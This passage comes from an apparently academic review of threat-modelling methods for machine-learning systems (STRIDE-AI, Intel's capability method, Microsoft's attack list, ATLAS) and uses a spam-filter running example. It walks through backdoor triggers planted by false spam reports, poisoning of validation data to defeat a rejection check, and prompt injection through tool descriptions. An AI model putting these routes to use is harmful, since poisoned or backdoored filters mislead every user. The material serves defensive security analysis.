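| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through another asset | False reports shift the weights |
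| Integrity | Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | A spammer files reports |
| Availability | Withhold | Prevent access to it | An intruder deletes the weights |

Intel's grades separate attacks that need different controls, such as copying a model's weights and probing the model only by sending it test messages. STRIDE-AI covers both under a single entry, disclosure of model parameters.

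With graded capabilities, a poisoned filter also doesn't have to be classified as denial of service, because the attacker's capability is influence over its outputs. But availability has only one grade, so the method doesn't distinguish a filter that takes twenty times as long from one that has stopped.

Strong capabilities imply weaker ones. Someone who can make arbitrary changes to the archive can also make limited ones, add to it or delete it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that this person can also read all of it. That isn't always true, since a program can have permission to write to a file but not to read it, and an attacker who flips bits in a chip's memory may never see their original values. The researchers chose conservative rules because they think it's safer for an analyst to rule a capability out than to forget it.

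### Adding data without reading the rest

Contribute is the most useful of the nine capabilities. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". It describes the spam button exactly, because a user who reports a message adds a record to next week's training data but can't see or alter anyone else's reports.

In conventional software this is usually a modest power. A customer who adds a false address to a shop's database affects only their own deliveries. A learning algorithm, however, uses every record to set weights that it applies to everyone. If a spammer reports thousands of watch advertisements as legitimate, other people start to receive watch advertisements.

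The capability also doesn't depend on permission, so it avoids the word "unauthorized", which made STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity hard to apply to poisoning. The spammer has the capability because every account holder can contribute to the training data, and the analyst doesn't have to decide whether bad faith cancels permission.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, depends on the same capability. Suppose the email company adds an assistant that uses outside tools and combines each user's question with descriptions of those tools. A supplier who controls one of the descriptions can add instructions that the assistant will read along with the question, even though the supplier never sees the question.

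*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by attacking them, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that testers document what an attacker can influence as carefully as they document network access and privileges. It also ties these capabilities to kinds of attacker. A member of the public may influence prompts or uploaded files, an insider labels or feedback, and a supplier datasets. This helps because analysts can't judge how much a capability matters without knowing how many people have it.

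### How capabilities weaken

An attacker who controls one part of an asset normally has less control over the whole. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider a dataset with two sources, one the attacker controls and one the attacker can't see. People inspect the data while labelling it, so the attacker must keep any changes inconspicuous. The attacker can therefore make limited changes to the first source, can't do anything to the second, and can contribute to the dataset as a whole.

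This is a guideline, not a rule that a program could apply. In another passage they write that arbitrary changes to a subset of the raw data count as limited changes to the dataset, not as contributing. Either classification is reasonable, since the definition of limited changes includes changing a subset. The choice matters because they assume that someone who can make limited changes can also read part of the asset, whereas a contributor sees only their own data. Two analysts could therefore classify the same supplier differently and produce different lists of attacks.

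Capabilities also weaken as they pass from one asset to another that depends on it. Even someone who can rewrite the entire training set can only influence the model, because the learning algorithm determines the weights. In the spam filter, someone who can contribute to the training data can influence the weights, and through them the verdicts.

"Weaker" means that the attacker reaches the asset less directly, not that less harm follows. For instance, the researchers who distorted the warfarin doses did so only by adding samples.

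Reading works in the opposite direction, from the model back to the data. A model retains traces of its training data, so anyone who can query the filter may be able to inspect its training messages indirectly, even if the company keeps them on a disconnected server. STRIDE-AI leaves this disclosure threat out of its row for labelled data.

What an attacker can do also depends on the lifecycle stage. A training program only needs to read the archive. If the company gives it read-only permission, an intruder who takes over the program can't alter the stored messages, but can still alter the copies the program is about to learn from. This may be harder to detect afterwards because the archive is unchanged. A list that names only the asset, "labelled data", doesn't distinguish the two cases.

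### Assumptions about bought-in components

Few companies build a whole AI system themselves. If the email company bases its filter on a language model that another developer trained, it can't examine that developer's servers for vulnerabilities. Assuming that an attacker had full control of everything would make the analysis useless, because every attack in the catalogue would seem possible.

In the Intel method, the company records which capabilities an attacker might have gained before the component arrived, and why. For the language model, it might record that anyone could have contributed to the training data, because the developer collected text from public websites. It might also record that nobody changed the weights after training, because the developer signed the file. Under the rule for dependent assets, the first assumption still gives outsiders influence over the weights, and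 the signature does not remove that influence.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept three kinds of justification: records of where the component came from, the producer's reputation, and facts about the component itself, such as wide use and study by researchers. Provenance records are the best of these because they can rule out specific changes. Wide use is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a million people can use the model without any of them typing the trigger.

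Because the assumptions concern the producer, a company can reuse them for every product that contains the same component, provided it checks that they still hold. Producers could also publish guarantees in the same terms without opening up their systems. ThreatFinderAI's users can draw the bought-in model and its data collection, as von der Assen and colleagues recommend, but the stencils don't record how far the company trusts either one.

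### Matching a footprint to a library of attacks

The company now has a list of pairs, each with an asset and a capability an attacker could gain over it. Some pairs come from vulnerabilities in its own system and others from its assumptions about suppliers. The Intel method's term for the full list is the adversary's footprint.

Separately, security experts build a library of attacks. For each attack, they record which assets the attacker must reach and the minimum capability needed over each. A program then compares each attack's requirements with the footprint, counting implied capabilities. If the footprint meets all the requirements, the attack is in scope and the program lists the vulnerabilities that make it possible. Otherwise, the attack is out of scope and the program reports which requirement is unmet.

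The two lists can change independently. When researchers publish a new attack, somebody adds its requirements to the library, and the company reruns the comparison without studying its own system again. Specialists can also divide the work. A hardware engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can report that a fault would let an attacker briefly alter the weights, and the library shows which attacks this allows. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have automated the comparison, but they were still building the library when they described it.

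The published algorithm doesn't check that one attacker holds all the capabilities an attack needs. Suppose a contractor can add messages to the training data but can't send mail through the filter, and the public can only send mail. The footprint contains both capabilities, so the algorithm reports any attack that needs both, even though the contractor would need an accomplice. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do tell analysts to consider attackers with different levels of access. The simplest way to follow that advice is to keep a separate footprint for each kind of attacker, then combine the footprints of attackers who could plausibly cooperate.

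### A backdoor needs two assets

Their worked example is a backdoor in a program that screens online advertisements for racism and political extremism. The attacker gets images with a faint pattern into the training data, labelled as harmless, so the program learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless advertisement. The attacker then buys advertising space and lays the same pattern over a racist advertisement.

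They describe four ways to get the pattern into the training data:

| Route | Capability over the training data |
|---|---|
| Publish a dataset that contains the pattern and get the victim to use it | Make limited changes |
| Alter the victim's data during collection or in storage | Make limited changes |
| Alter the data just before training, through a compromised augmentation library | Make arbitrary changes |
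| Submit data to the victim's collection or retraining process | Contribute |

The first two routes and the last require changes that are hard to notice, because somebody may look at the data. The third doesn't, because augmentation produces new copies on every pass through the training set, and storing them all for review would be impractical.

The library records only the minimum capability, "contribute". If it had recorded "limited changes" instead, the company would have matched the first three routes but missed the fourth, the only one that needs no foothold in anyone's systems and no access to anyone else's data.

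Second, the attacker must make limited changes to the inputs so that the pattern appears in the advertisement. An attacker who meets both requirements can influence the verdict, but only on inputs with the pattern and only towards "harmless".

The email company's spammer meets both requirements easily. From the two thousand accounts, the spammer reports messages with an odd string of characters in the subject line as legitimate. That is contributing to the training data. Later the spammer puts the same string in real advertisements, and anyone who writes an email can do that. The outcome depends on the combination:

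| | Spammer can put the string in incoming mail | Spammer can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Spammer can add training data** | The backdoor works | The filter learns the string but never meets it |
| **Spammer can't** | The string means nothing to the filter | No effect |

The company can therefore stop this backdoor by ignoring reports from new accounts or by removing odd strings from subject lines before the filter reads them. Removing the strings still leaves the spammer free to contribute false reports, though, which can make the filter worse for everybody. The company could also allow both the reports and the strings but limit the damage, for instance by having a second filter with different training data check each verdict. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard when retraining would be expensive.

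A table with one row per asset can't show any of this. STRIDE-AI has an entry for tampering with labelled data, but its general tables have no row for incoming messages. If an analyst added one and marked tampering there too, the table would list both halves of the backdoor in separate rows. It still wouldn't show that they belong to one attack, or that blocking either half would stop it.

Scoring the rows doesn't help. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a spammer can get enough false reports into the training data, and a 10% chance that the string survives the cleaning of subject lines. If the two are independent, the backdoor has a 5% chance of working. A team that rated each row separately, as Mauri and Damiani did with DREAD, would have no row for that combined figure.

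The limitation comes from the table, not from starting with assets, since the Intel method also starts with them. Mauri and Damiani's threat trees could have handled it because they can join two conditions with "and", but in the solar power case each tree covers a single threat to a single asset. A tree with "the backdoor works" at the top, and one branch each for the training data and the incoming mail, would express the same requirement as the Intel library.

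## What mapping by asset adds to mapping by attack

Asset-based methods take a lot of work. A team can more quickly go through a list of published attacks and ask which would succeed against its system. Mapping by asset is worth the extra effort only if it reveals threats or supports decisions that the attack list doesn't.

### Methods that start from attacks

The best-known list is in Microsoft's 2019 guidance. Marshall and colleagues describe eleven attacks on machine learning, two of which they divide into variants. For each one they suggest controls, rate the severity and name a conventional parallel, meaning the familiar security problem that it most resembles:

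| Attack | Conventional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation that produces any wrong answer, or lowers confidence | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Targeted data poisoning | A trojaned computer that keeps the attacker in the network | Critical |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
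| Model inversion | Covert information disclosure | Important; critical for sensitive data |
| Membership inference | A data privacy problem | Left to privacy staff |
| Model stealing | Information disclosure, or "read-only tampering" | Moderate or important |
| Reprogramming a neural network | Abuse of a service | Important to critical |
| Misleading objects in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
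| Malicious provider recovers training data | Information disclosure | Moderate; important for personal data |
| Poisoned public models | Compromise of a third-party component | Critical |
| Backdoor planted by an outside trainer | Compromise of a security component or update service | Critical |
| Exploiting ordinary software libraries | Compromised open-source library | Up to critical |

The parallels help a security engineer who has never seen a poisoned model to judge how serious one is. They work less well as a classification. "Read-only tampering" is a contradiction, because someone who only reads changes nothing, and Marshall and colleagues put a question mark after it. None of the parallels is to spoofing or repudiation.

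Other methods also put the same attack in different categories. Microsoft compares a perturbation that produces a chosen answer to elevation of privilege, while Siva Kumar's group at Microsoft and Harvard had called perturbation a violation of integrity, which makes it tampering. *ADMIn* (2024), by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, calls it "a classic spoofing threat". The ADMIn method sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or its inputs, then places them in a diagram of the development process. Disagreement over categories matters little here because the analyst already knows the attack and can look up its controls directly. ADMIn makes the STRIDE step optional, and neither of its case studies used it.

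MITRE's ATLAS arranges attack techniques by their place in an attacker's plan, from reconnaissance to exfiltration and impact. It is a companion to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional systems, and draws on red-team demonstrations, observed attacks and academic research. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that a defender using ATLAS looks for weaknesses in the product that would let someone complete each step of an attack. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope.

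To get past the spam filter, the spammer would learn how the reporting button works, open accounts, file false reports, wait for the weekly retraining and then send the advertisements. With the steps listed in order, the company can see several places to interrupt the plan. For example, it could make accounts harder to open in bulk without changing the learning algorithm.

Wilhjelm and Younis (2020), in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation*, combine attack lists with the older Microsoft procedure. They draw a data flow diagram, use STRIDE to find threats, rank them with Microsoft's "bug bar" (a table of criteria for each severity level) and take controls from Microsoft's attack list. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), object that the diagram shows the model as a single process and doesn't separate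 the application from the company's model storage. They also point out that Wilhjelm and Younis look only for attacks specific to machine learning and don't cover the whole lifecycle.

### Another method called STRIDE-AI

In May 2026, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz published a framework for generative AI that is also called *STRIDE-AI*. It is unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's method, which they do not cite. They give each category one main attack and one example:

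| Threat category | Main attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A site offers free GPT-4 access and records the proprietary code that users enter |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Somebody plants backdoor triggers in training data |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | With logging disabled, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
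| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | "Sponge" inputs make the model use as much time and energy as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt gets a language model to ignore its safety training |

This table is easy to remember. Its example of repudiation concerns a model's output, whereas Mauri and Damiani's is an attacker who deletes a login record. The table also covers jailbreaks, which fit badly into the older method because Mauri and Damiani define authorization as a limit on who can use the model. A paying customer who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules hasn't violated that limit.

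If each category has one main attack, teams may not look for others. An analyst who reads "tampering" as "poisoning" could miss an altered input. One who reads "information disclosure" as "model inversion" could miss model stealing and membership inference, although Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz mention both elsewhere. Their procedure includes a step for discovering assets before threat modelling begins, but the threat table doesn't connect the six attacks to particular assets.

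### Poisoned spam reports, analysed both ways

Suppose the email company receives 10,000 reports in a week, and 1,000 of them come from the spammer's accounts, each marking an advertisement for watches as legitimate. The company keeps a random 2,000 of the reports as validation data and trains the filter on the rest. About 200 of the validation reports are false.

An analyst who starts from Microsoft's list will quickly find targeted data poisoning. In one of its examples, which is almost the same attack, somebody submits antivirus software as malware so that a classifier will block it. Marshall and colleagues rate the severity as critical and suggest several controls. The company could monitor its training data daily for unusual changes, remove suspicious samples or choose a learning algorithm that tolerates some bad data. It could also use "reject on negative impact", which means training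 the filter with and without a batch of reports and discarding the batch if it makes the filter worse.

An analyst who starts from STRIDE-AI finds spoofing and tampering in the row for labelled data. One of the listed failure modes, adding enough false labels, describes the attack but not how to stop it. The analyst then follows the second step of FMEA, working out which other assets depend on the same reports, and finds that the validation data do.

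The false reports can defeat the last of Microsoft's controls. Suppose the filter trained without the spammer's reports makes 20 errors on the 1,800 honest validation reports. Its output also differs from all 200 false ones, so the company counts 220 errors. The output of the filter trained with the spammer's reports matches the false ones. That filter makes the same 20 errors and misses 30 watch advertisements that honest users reported, so the company counts 50 errors. The company concludes that the false reports improved the filter and keeps them.

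On the honest reports alone, the counts would have been 20 and 50, and the company would have rejected the batch. It should therefore validate the filter on messages that its own staff have labelled. The two analyses produce different results:

| | Starting from Microsoft's attacks | Starting from STRIDE-AI's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Threat found | Targeted data poisoning | Spoofing and tampering with labelled data |
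| Severity | Critical | None until the team scores it |
| Controls | Several specific ones | None in the table |
| Other assets to check | None listed for this attack | Validation data, if the team traces dependencies |

Microsoft's review questions might have led to the same discovery, since they include how the team would know if its data were poisoned. The asset-based analyst also had to trace the dependencies, a step that Mauri and Damiani describe but never demonstrate. A team that looked up only the row for labelled data would have learned less than one that used Microsoft's questions.

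### What an empty cell can reveal

An attack list doesn't show which assets it leaves out. None of Microsoft's eleven attacks targets validation data, held-out test cases or hyper-parameters, but a reader could easily miss this. STRIDE-AI has a row for each of these assets, and an analyst can ask why 64 of the 108 cells in its tables are empty.

An empty cell in STRIDE-AI's tables can mean either that somebody ruled out the threat or that nobody considered it, and the tables don't show which. The missing entry for tampering with raw data looks like an oversight. Because a completed table looks thorough, an analyst who trusts the empty cells may be worse off than one with a plain list.

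An asset table can't show which assets it leaves out either. Checking STRIDE-AI's three tables against Microsoft's attack list exposes one such gap. The last attack on the list exploits ordinary software libraries, and it doesn't fit in any of the tables because they leave out tools.

Teams can fix the first problem by writing a short reason in every empty cell. For example, a team might leave out disclosure of labelled data and write "the labels are already public". If nobody can think of a reason, the threat belongs in the analysis. Doing this for 64 cells might take a couple of hours, and the team could start with the assets it cares about most.

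### From a violated property to a control

Mauri and Damiani say that their focus on security properties helps analysts choose controls. For example, a loss of integrity suggests digital signatures or stricter editing permissions, and a loss of confidentiality suggests encryption. But in their 2021 paper they say that choosing controls is outside the paper's scope. In both that paper and their 2022 paper, they say that no framework of security controls designed for machine learning is available, and in 2022 they leave the question of how far general standards such as ISO 27001 can help to future research.

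Security properties are also too broad to determine which control to use. An intruder, a dishonest contractor and a spammer with two thousand accounts can all damage the integrity of the training labels. Stricter editing permissions would stop the intruder, but not the contractor, who needs permission to do the job, or the spammer, who affects the labels through the public button. Attack lists are more specific. For model stealing, for example, Marshall and colleagues recommend returning less detail with each prediction, rounding confidence values and answering only queries in the expected format.

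The property is more useful for checking whether the controls are sufficient. All three controls concern queries, so they don't stop a thief who breaks into a server and copies the model file. Jaal and Bahsi describe theft both through queries and through a weakness in the model registry, where a company stores its finished models. Microsoft's guidance covers the break-in only through its general advice to maintain conventional security. An analyst who has written "confidentiality of the weights" has a reason to check both routes. Similarly, in the solar power case, the analyst checked the signatures against everything that needed integrity and found that they protected the readings but not the labels.

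A team can therefore take candidate controls from the attack list and use the property to decide whether they are enough.

### Reusing the analysis

Researchers publish new attack techniques faster than most companies can review their products. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that defenders using methods like ATLAS can't keep up, because they have to re-examine the product for each attack, and sometimes for each step of an attack. With their own method, a defender surveys the product only once, and a program compares the survey with every attack in the library.

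Suppose a company wants to check three products against 40 attacks. If its staff start from the attacks, they must carry out 120 investigations, and each new attack adds three more. With the Intel method, the staff survey the three products while specialists describe the 40 attacks, for a total of 43 tasks. Each new attack then adds one description, which other companies can share.

This comparison exaggerates how much work the surveys save. Many attacks share steps, so a company that has worked out whether a spammer can open a thousand accounts can reuse the answer for other attacks. The surveys also have to record everything that a future attack might depend on. For instance, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attack that infers a model's architecture from how long the model takes to run. If the surveys covered who could read the model file but not who could time its answers, the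 program would wrongly report this attack as out of scope, which is worse than having to do another investigation.

STRIDE-AI benefits less from reuse than Intel's method does. Its tables record threat categories but not what an attacker needs to succeed, so a program can't match new attacks to them. Someone has to read each new attack paper and decide which rows it affects. The list of assets and their dependencies is still reusable, and it may take the most work to produce.

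### Sharing the work among specialists

Both approaches are meant to involve people who aren't experts on AI attacks. Marshall and colleagues wrote their guidance so that data scientists and security engineers could discuss threats without learning each other's jobs. Wilhjelm and Younis hope their method will help team members who have only domain-specific knowledge.

One advantage of mapping by asset is that people know the assets they work with. The person who manages the email company's labelling can explain how wrong labels get into the dataset without having heard of label flipping. With an attack list, the same person has to recognize a technique from the research literature and then work out whether it applies.

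Jaal and Bahsi object that the FMEA in STRIDE-AI is complex to carry out, especially for IT and security staff who don't know safety engineering. They prefer plain STRIDE because it is widely known and easy to understand. Their criticism is fair if a security team has to do the whole analysis by itself, but weaker if the people responsible for each asset do the first three steps, as Mauri and Damiani intend.

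Somebody still has to know about the attacks, though. A database administrator may not mention that outsiders can read the filter's error reports, because the reports contain no passwords or private mail. Only someone who knows how attackers choose their inputs would see that the reports help them learn which advertisements get through. Intel's library supplies that knowledge after the survey, but someone first has to ask the administrator about the reports. This is more likely with a standard list of assets that includes validation results.

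### Systems bought from others

Kumar and colleagues suggest that asset-based analysis suits developers and vendors but may not be the best approach for organizations that buy AI software. They don't explain why, but an obvious reason is that buyers may not know enough about the assets. For example, a company that buys a spam filter can't list the ways its training labels could fail if the vendor won't say where the labels came from.

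However, ADMIn has much the same problem. Its users start with a diagram of how the developers built the software, from gathering requirements to evaluating the model, and adapt it to the product. A buyer may not know those details either. Kumar and colleagues worked with the developers in both case studies, one on an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals and the other on software that detects potholes. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, take the opposite view and describe STRIDE-AI as approachable by consumers, also without giving evidence.

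Three of the attacks on Microsoft's list involve suppliers: a provider who recovers private training data, a poisoned public model, and an outside trainer who plants a backdoor. To prevent the backdoor, Marshall and colleagues recommend training sensitive models in-house, which doesn't help a company that is buying a model because it can't train one.

Such a company can still analyse the assets it controls, such as incoming mail, from which it can remove possible backdoor triggers. It can also write down its assumptions about the vendor's part of the system, as Intel's method requires. If the vendor later admits that strangers could add to the training data, the company will know which of its conclusions to reconsider.

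### Shostack's objection to assets

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the Microsoft article on STRIDE that Hernan led, thinks assets are a poor place to start. On his blog, Shostack + Friends (2014), he accepts that they may help a team prioritize threats, but argues that this is no reason to start with them or focus on them. He uses a retail bank as an example because everyone agrees that money is its asset, which avoids arguments about definitions. Even in this easy case, an analyst who knows that the bank must protect money still doesn't know which of its hundreds of programs to examine.

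He also objects to the word "asset". Another post on *Shostack + Friends* distinguishes three meanings: things you want to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones to either. An appendix on assets in his book, available through Packt, tells readers to consider "the risks and difficulties of asset-centric modeling" before using it, then includes computers among the possible assets. Microsoft's magazine column *Security Briefs*, however, warns that treating a web server as an asset leads to "madness", and limits the term to digital things that an attacker wants to read, tamper with or make unavailable.

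In machine learning, too, the three meanings of "asset" don't always cover the same things. The species app's model and training data are public, so Kumar and colleagues rule out theft, but they still consider poisoning a threat. A team that thought of assets only as things attackers want to take would leave the model off its list.

A standard inventory removes much of this ambiguity. Once a team has agreed to analyse its labels, weights and validation data, it doesn't need to settle what kind of asset each one is. Such an inventory is easier to draw up in machine learning than in banking, because most machine learning projects go through similar stages and produce similar assets.

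Shostack's objection about where to start still applies to the inventory. He would begin with "What are we working on?" because, he argues in *Threat Modeling: What, Why, and How?*, a team ought to be able to answer it. STRIDE-AI is closer to this approach than its own label, "asset-centered", suggests. In the solar power case, the expert first breaks down the architecture and then marks the assets on a diagram. Jaal and Bahsi complain that the diagram uses non-standard notation and that its link to the threats is unclear. Both problems are worth fixing because the diagram shows where each asset comes from and who can reach it.

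### How much asset tables owe to known attacks

Mauri and Damiani contrast their method with those that provide "a static taxonomy of adversarial actions". But their tables include a column of known attacks, and many of the other entries seem to come from it. The only entry for learned indexes, for example, matches a published attack. If asset tables only rearrange published attacks, they can't help anyone anticipate new ones. Kumar and colleagues prefer to start from attacks partly because they can build a taxonomy directly from existing research.

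Starting from properties seems to help analysts anticipate some attacks, but not reliably. Dwork defined differential privacy in 2006, and Shokri and colleagues published their well-known membership inference attack on machine learning models in 2017. Anyone who had checked a trained model against Dwork's definition before then would already have been asking whether the model revealed who was in its training set.

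Perturbation attacks are a counterexample, because nothing in STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity suggests that faint noise might make a model misread an X-ray. An analyst has to know something about how models behave to expect that. The Shostack + Friends Blog leaves open whether to treat such attacks as subsets of STRIDE or build a new threat model around them.

Mauri and Damiani expect teams to keep updating their failure modes from the latest research, so their method depends on attack research as much as ATLAS does. MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS whenever someone reports one, while the data rows in STRIDE-AI's general table stayed nearly the same from 2021 to 2022, so it is a little unfair to call the attack catalogues static.

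### Long lists and priorities

STRIDE-AI's 44 entries are a lot for a small team, and they all look equally important. Microsoft's list is shorter and has severity ratings, but these mostly describe the attack, not the system. For example, Microsoft rates targeted poisoning as critical whether the model sorts advertisements or detects tumours.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz try to take the system into account by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. Likelihood depends on how much expertise and equipment an attack requires. Direct prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 because automated tools make it easy, while poisoning a model's weights has a likelihood of 1.

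Even if poisoned weights would be catastrophic, with the highest impact rating of 5, the score is only 1 × 5 = 5, and the risk is still low. But a well-funded attacker might choose the attacks that need the most resources for an important target. A team could avoid underrating such attacks by setting a minimum rating for catastrophic failures, much as Mauri and Damiani suggest for DREAD scores.

Assets can help here, as Shostack concedes. Before looking at threats, the email company could ask which assets would cause the most harm if they were stolen, altered or lost. It might put users' mail and the training labels first, and leave out the hardware design because it rents standard chips. This shortens the table before anyone has to estimate how likely an attack is. But it should keep stepping stones on the list, such as validation data, which may look worthless until someone uses them to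 get a poisoned filter approved.

### Using both

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think defenders will benefit most from combining mapping by asset with mapping by attack. They suggest that ATLAS and similar catalogues could record which assets each attack requires, so that people could look up assets by attack or attacks by asset.

Jaal and Bahsi have already tried a combination on a system that monitors patients' blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen levels. They included the machine learning pipeline in the data flow diagram, applied STRIDE to each element and used attack lists from NIST and Microsoft to work out what each threat would involve. For the machine learning parts, they found eight threats specific to machine learning and ten conventional ones.

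Mapping by asset reveals two places where poisoning can occur. An attacker could alter the training data as it is sent to the training program, or break into the program that prepares the data. An authenticated connection helps prevent the first attack but not the second. A team that only ticked "data poisoning" on a list of attacks might protect one route and overlook the other.

The team also drew its trust boundaries on the assumption that the organization's own procedures protect the trained model as it passes from training to tuning, so it didn't look for threats to the model there. STRIDE-AI has an entry for tampering with trained models wherever they are, and with it the team would at least have had to justify that assumption.

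A team that wants the advantages of both approaches could work in this order:

1. Draw the system, including the training pipeline and anything that comes from suppliers.
2. Mark the assets on the drawing, and note which ones depend on others.
3. For the most important assets, go through all six threat categories and write a reason for each one that doesn't apply.
4. Place every attack from a current list on the assets it needs, using a threat tree if it needs more than one.
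5. Take controls from the attack list, and check whether they protect the property on every route to the asset.

The fourth step checks the two lists against each other. If an attack doesn't match any listed asset, the team has left out an asset. If an important asset has a threat but no known attack, the team should ask what somebody would have to do to carry out the threat. In the case of the email company's validation data, they would only have to press the spam button.

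## How far these methods have been tested

The evidence for asset-based methods is of three kinds. In an illustration, a method's designers apply it to a system themselves, as Mauri and Damiani did with the solar power plants. This shows that someone can complete the steps, but the designers choose the system and already know what each step is for. In a trial, other people use the method, which can reveal what they misunderstand or overlook. In a comparison, similar people analyse the same system with different methods. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell whether a method helps a team find more threats than the team would have found anyway.

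To compare STRIDE-AI with Microsoft's attack list, the email company could randomly divide its engineers into teams, assign each method to half the teams and give everyone one afternoon. It would also need a list of real threats to check the results against. If that list has 20 threats and a team reports ten, eight of them on the list, the team's precision is 80% (eight of its ten reports are correct) and its recall is 40% (it found eight of the 20 real threats). Both figures matter, since a team could reach perfect recall by reporting everything it can think of.

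Mauri and Damiani give neither figure for STRIDE-AI. Researchers have measured both for conventional STRIDE, so those results are the best available yardstick.

### Precision and recall of conventional STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. The teams used STRIDE-per-element and a catalogue of example threats for each category. Two of the researchers marked the teams' reports independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the threats.

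Average precision was 81%, but average recall was 36%. A typical team reported 21 correct threats and five false ones, and missed 39. It found about 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, not counting time spent writing them up.

The teams' results varied widely. The best team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system but also reported 15 false ones, while the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats. The students rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues concluded that they didn't realize how much they had missed. This is a reason to be careful with trials that mainly ask people how they liked a tool.

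The teams missed more threats in denial of service than in any other category, almost three times as many as they found there. Denial of service is also the most common entry in STRIDE-AI's tables, where it covers inaccurate models as well as unavailable ones, so people using STRIDE-AI could miss these threats too.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with authentication and authorization already in place. Their diagrams were about three times as large. Precision fell to 76%, recall to 31% and the rate to 0.5 correct threats per hour.

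All the teams in that study used the same method, so it can't show whether another would have done better. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment in which 110 students, in 27 teams, analysed a home monitoring system. Some teams used STRIDE-per-element, which looks at one component at a time, and the others used STRIDE-per-interaction, which looks at pairs of connected components. Recall was 62% for STRIDE-per-element and 49% for STRIDE-per-interaction, and the difference was statistically significant. Precision was about 60% for both.

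Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in pairs. Precision was lower, at 40% for STRIDE-per-element and 43% for STRIDE-per-interaction, partly because some teams listed threats without describing them, and the researchers marked these as false. One pair had 63 false threats and seven correct ones. Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats, so they could not measure recall.

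Average recall in these studies therefore ranged from 31% to 62%. Professionals might do better than students. On the other hand, Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's own catalogue, so overlooking a real threat outside the catalogue didn't lower anyone's recall.

### Starting from assets at two vehicle companies

The closest thing to a fair test of starting from assets comes from the car industry. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared conventional STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that some of them had developed. An eSTRIDE team first lists the assets and rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each matter. It then follows the important assets through the diagram and skips threat categories that affect only low-rated properties. For example, if the integrity of a truck's software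 matters but its confidentiality doesn't, the team can skip information disclosure.

One company had security experts analyse a system for updating truck software. The other had security novices analyse a simulator for testing self-driving components. Each company had one team per method:

| | Experts, STRIDE | Experts, eSTRIDE | Novices, STRIDE | Novices, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
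| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| False threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams found a total of 23 high-priority threats, compared with 10 for the STRIDE teams. They found fewer of the other threats, 22 compared with 42, but this is a good trade-off if a company can fix only some of its problems. Among the experts, 13 of the 15 false threats were counted as false only because the report lacked detail, so the difference in false threats matters less than it seems to.

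Each company had one team per method, so differences between the teams could explain much of the result. Recall ranged from 13% to 96% among students who used the same method to analyse the publishing system. Tuma, who had helped develop eSTRIDE, marked the reports herself, though she discussed the doubtful cases with experts at the companies.

The overlap between teams can be used to estimate roughly how many threats both missed. The expert STRIDE team found 12 threats, including six of the 13 that the eSTRIDE team found. If it found the same share of all the threats in the system, the total would be 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. The same calculation for the novices gives 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91. Each team would then have found between 35% and 50% of the threats, much like the students. These totals are probably too high, because the two methods direct attention to different parts of a system, which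 reduces the overlap.

The experiment supports using assets to set priorities, which even Shostack accepts. It doesn't test STRIDE-AI's main idea, that an analyst will find threats by considering how a dataset or a model can fail. Neither analysis was about training data or weights.

### Seven people try ThreatFinderAI

People who didn't design ThreatFinderAI have tried it. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper on the tool, describes a workshop about a healthcare platform, then under development, that was to collect and share clinical data and train models on them.

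Four experts first analysed the platform without ThreatFinderAI. Two knew conventional security, one knew AI security and one was a data scientist. They searched industry reports and research papers by hand, examined ten areas of concern and identified 44 threats. ThreatFinderAI's library contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had identified.

Seven participants then watched a tutorial, received a description of the platform and analysed it with the tool. None of them reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The four experts assessed the results, and the participants scored the tool on the system usability scale, a standard set of ten questions that gives a score from 0 to 100:

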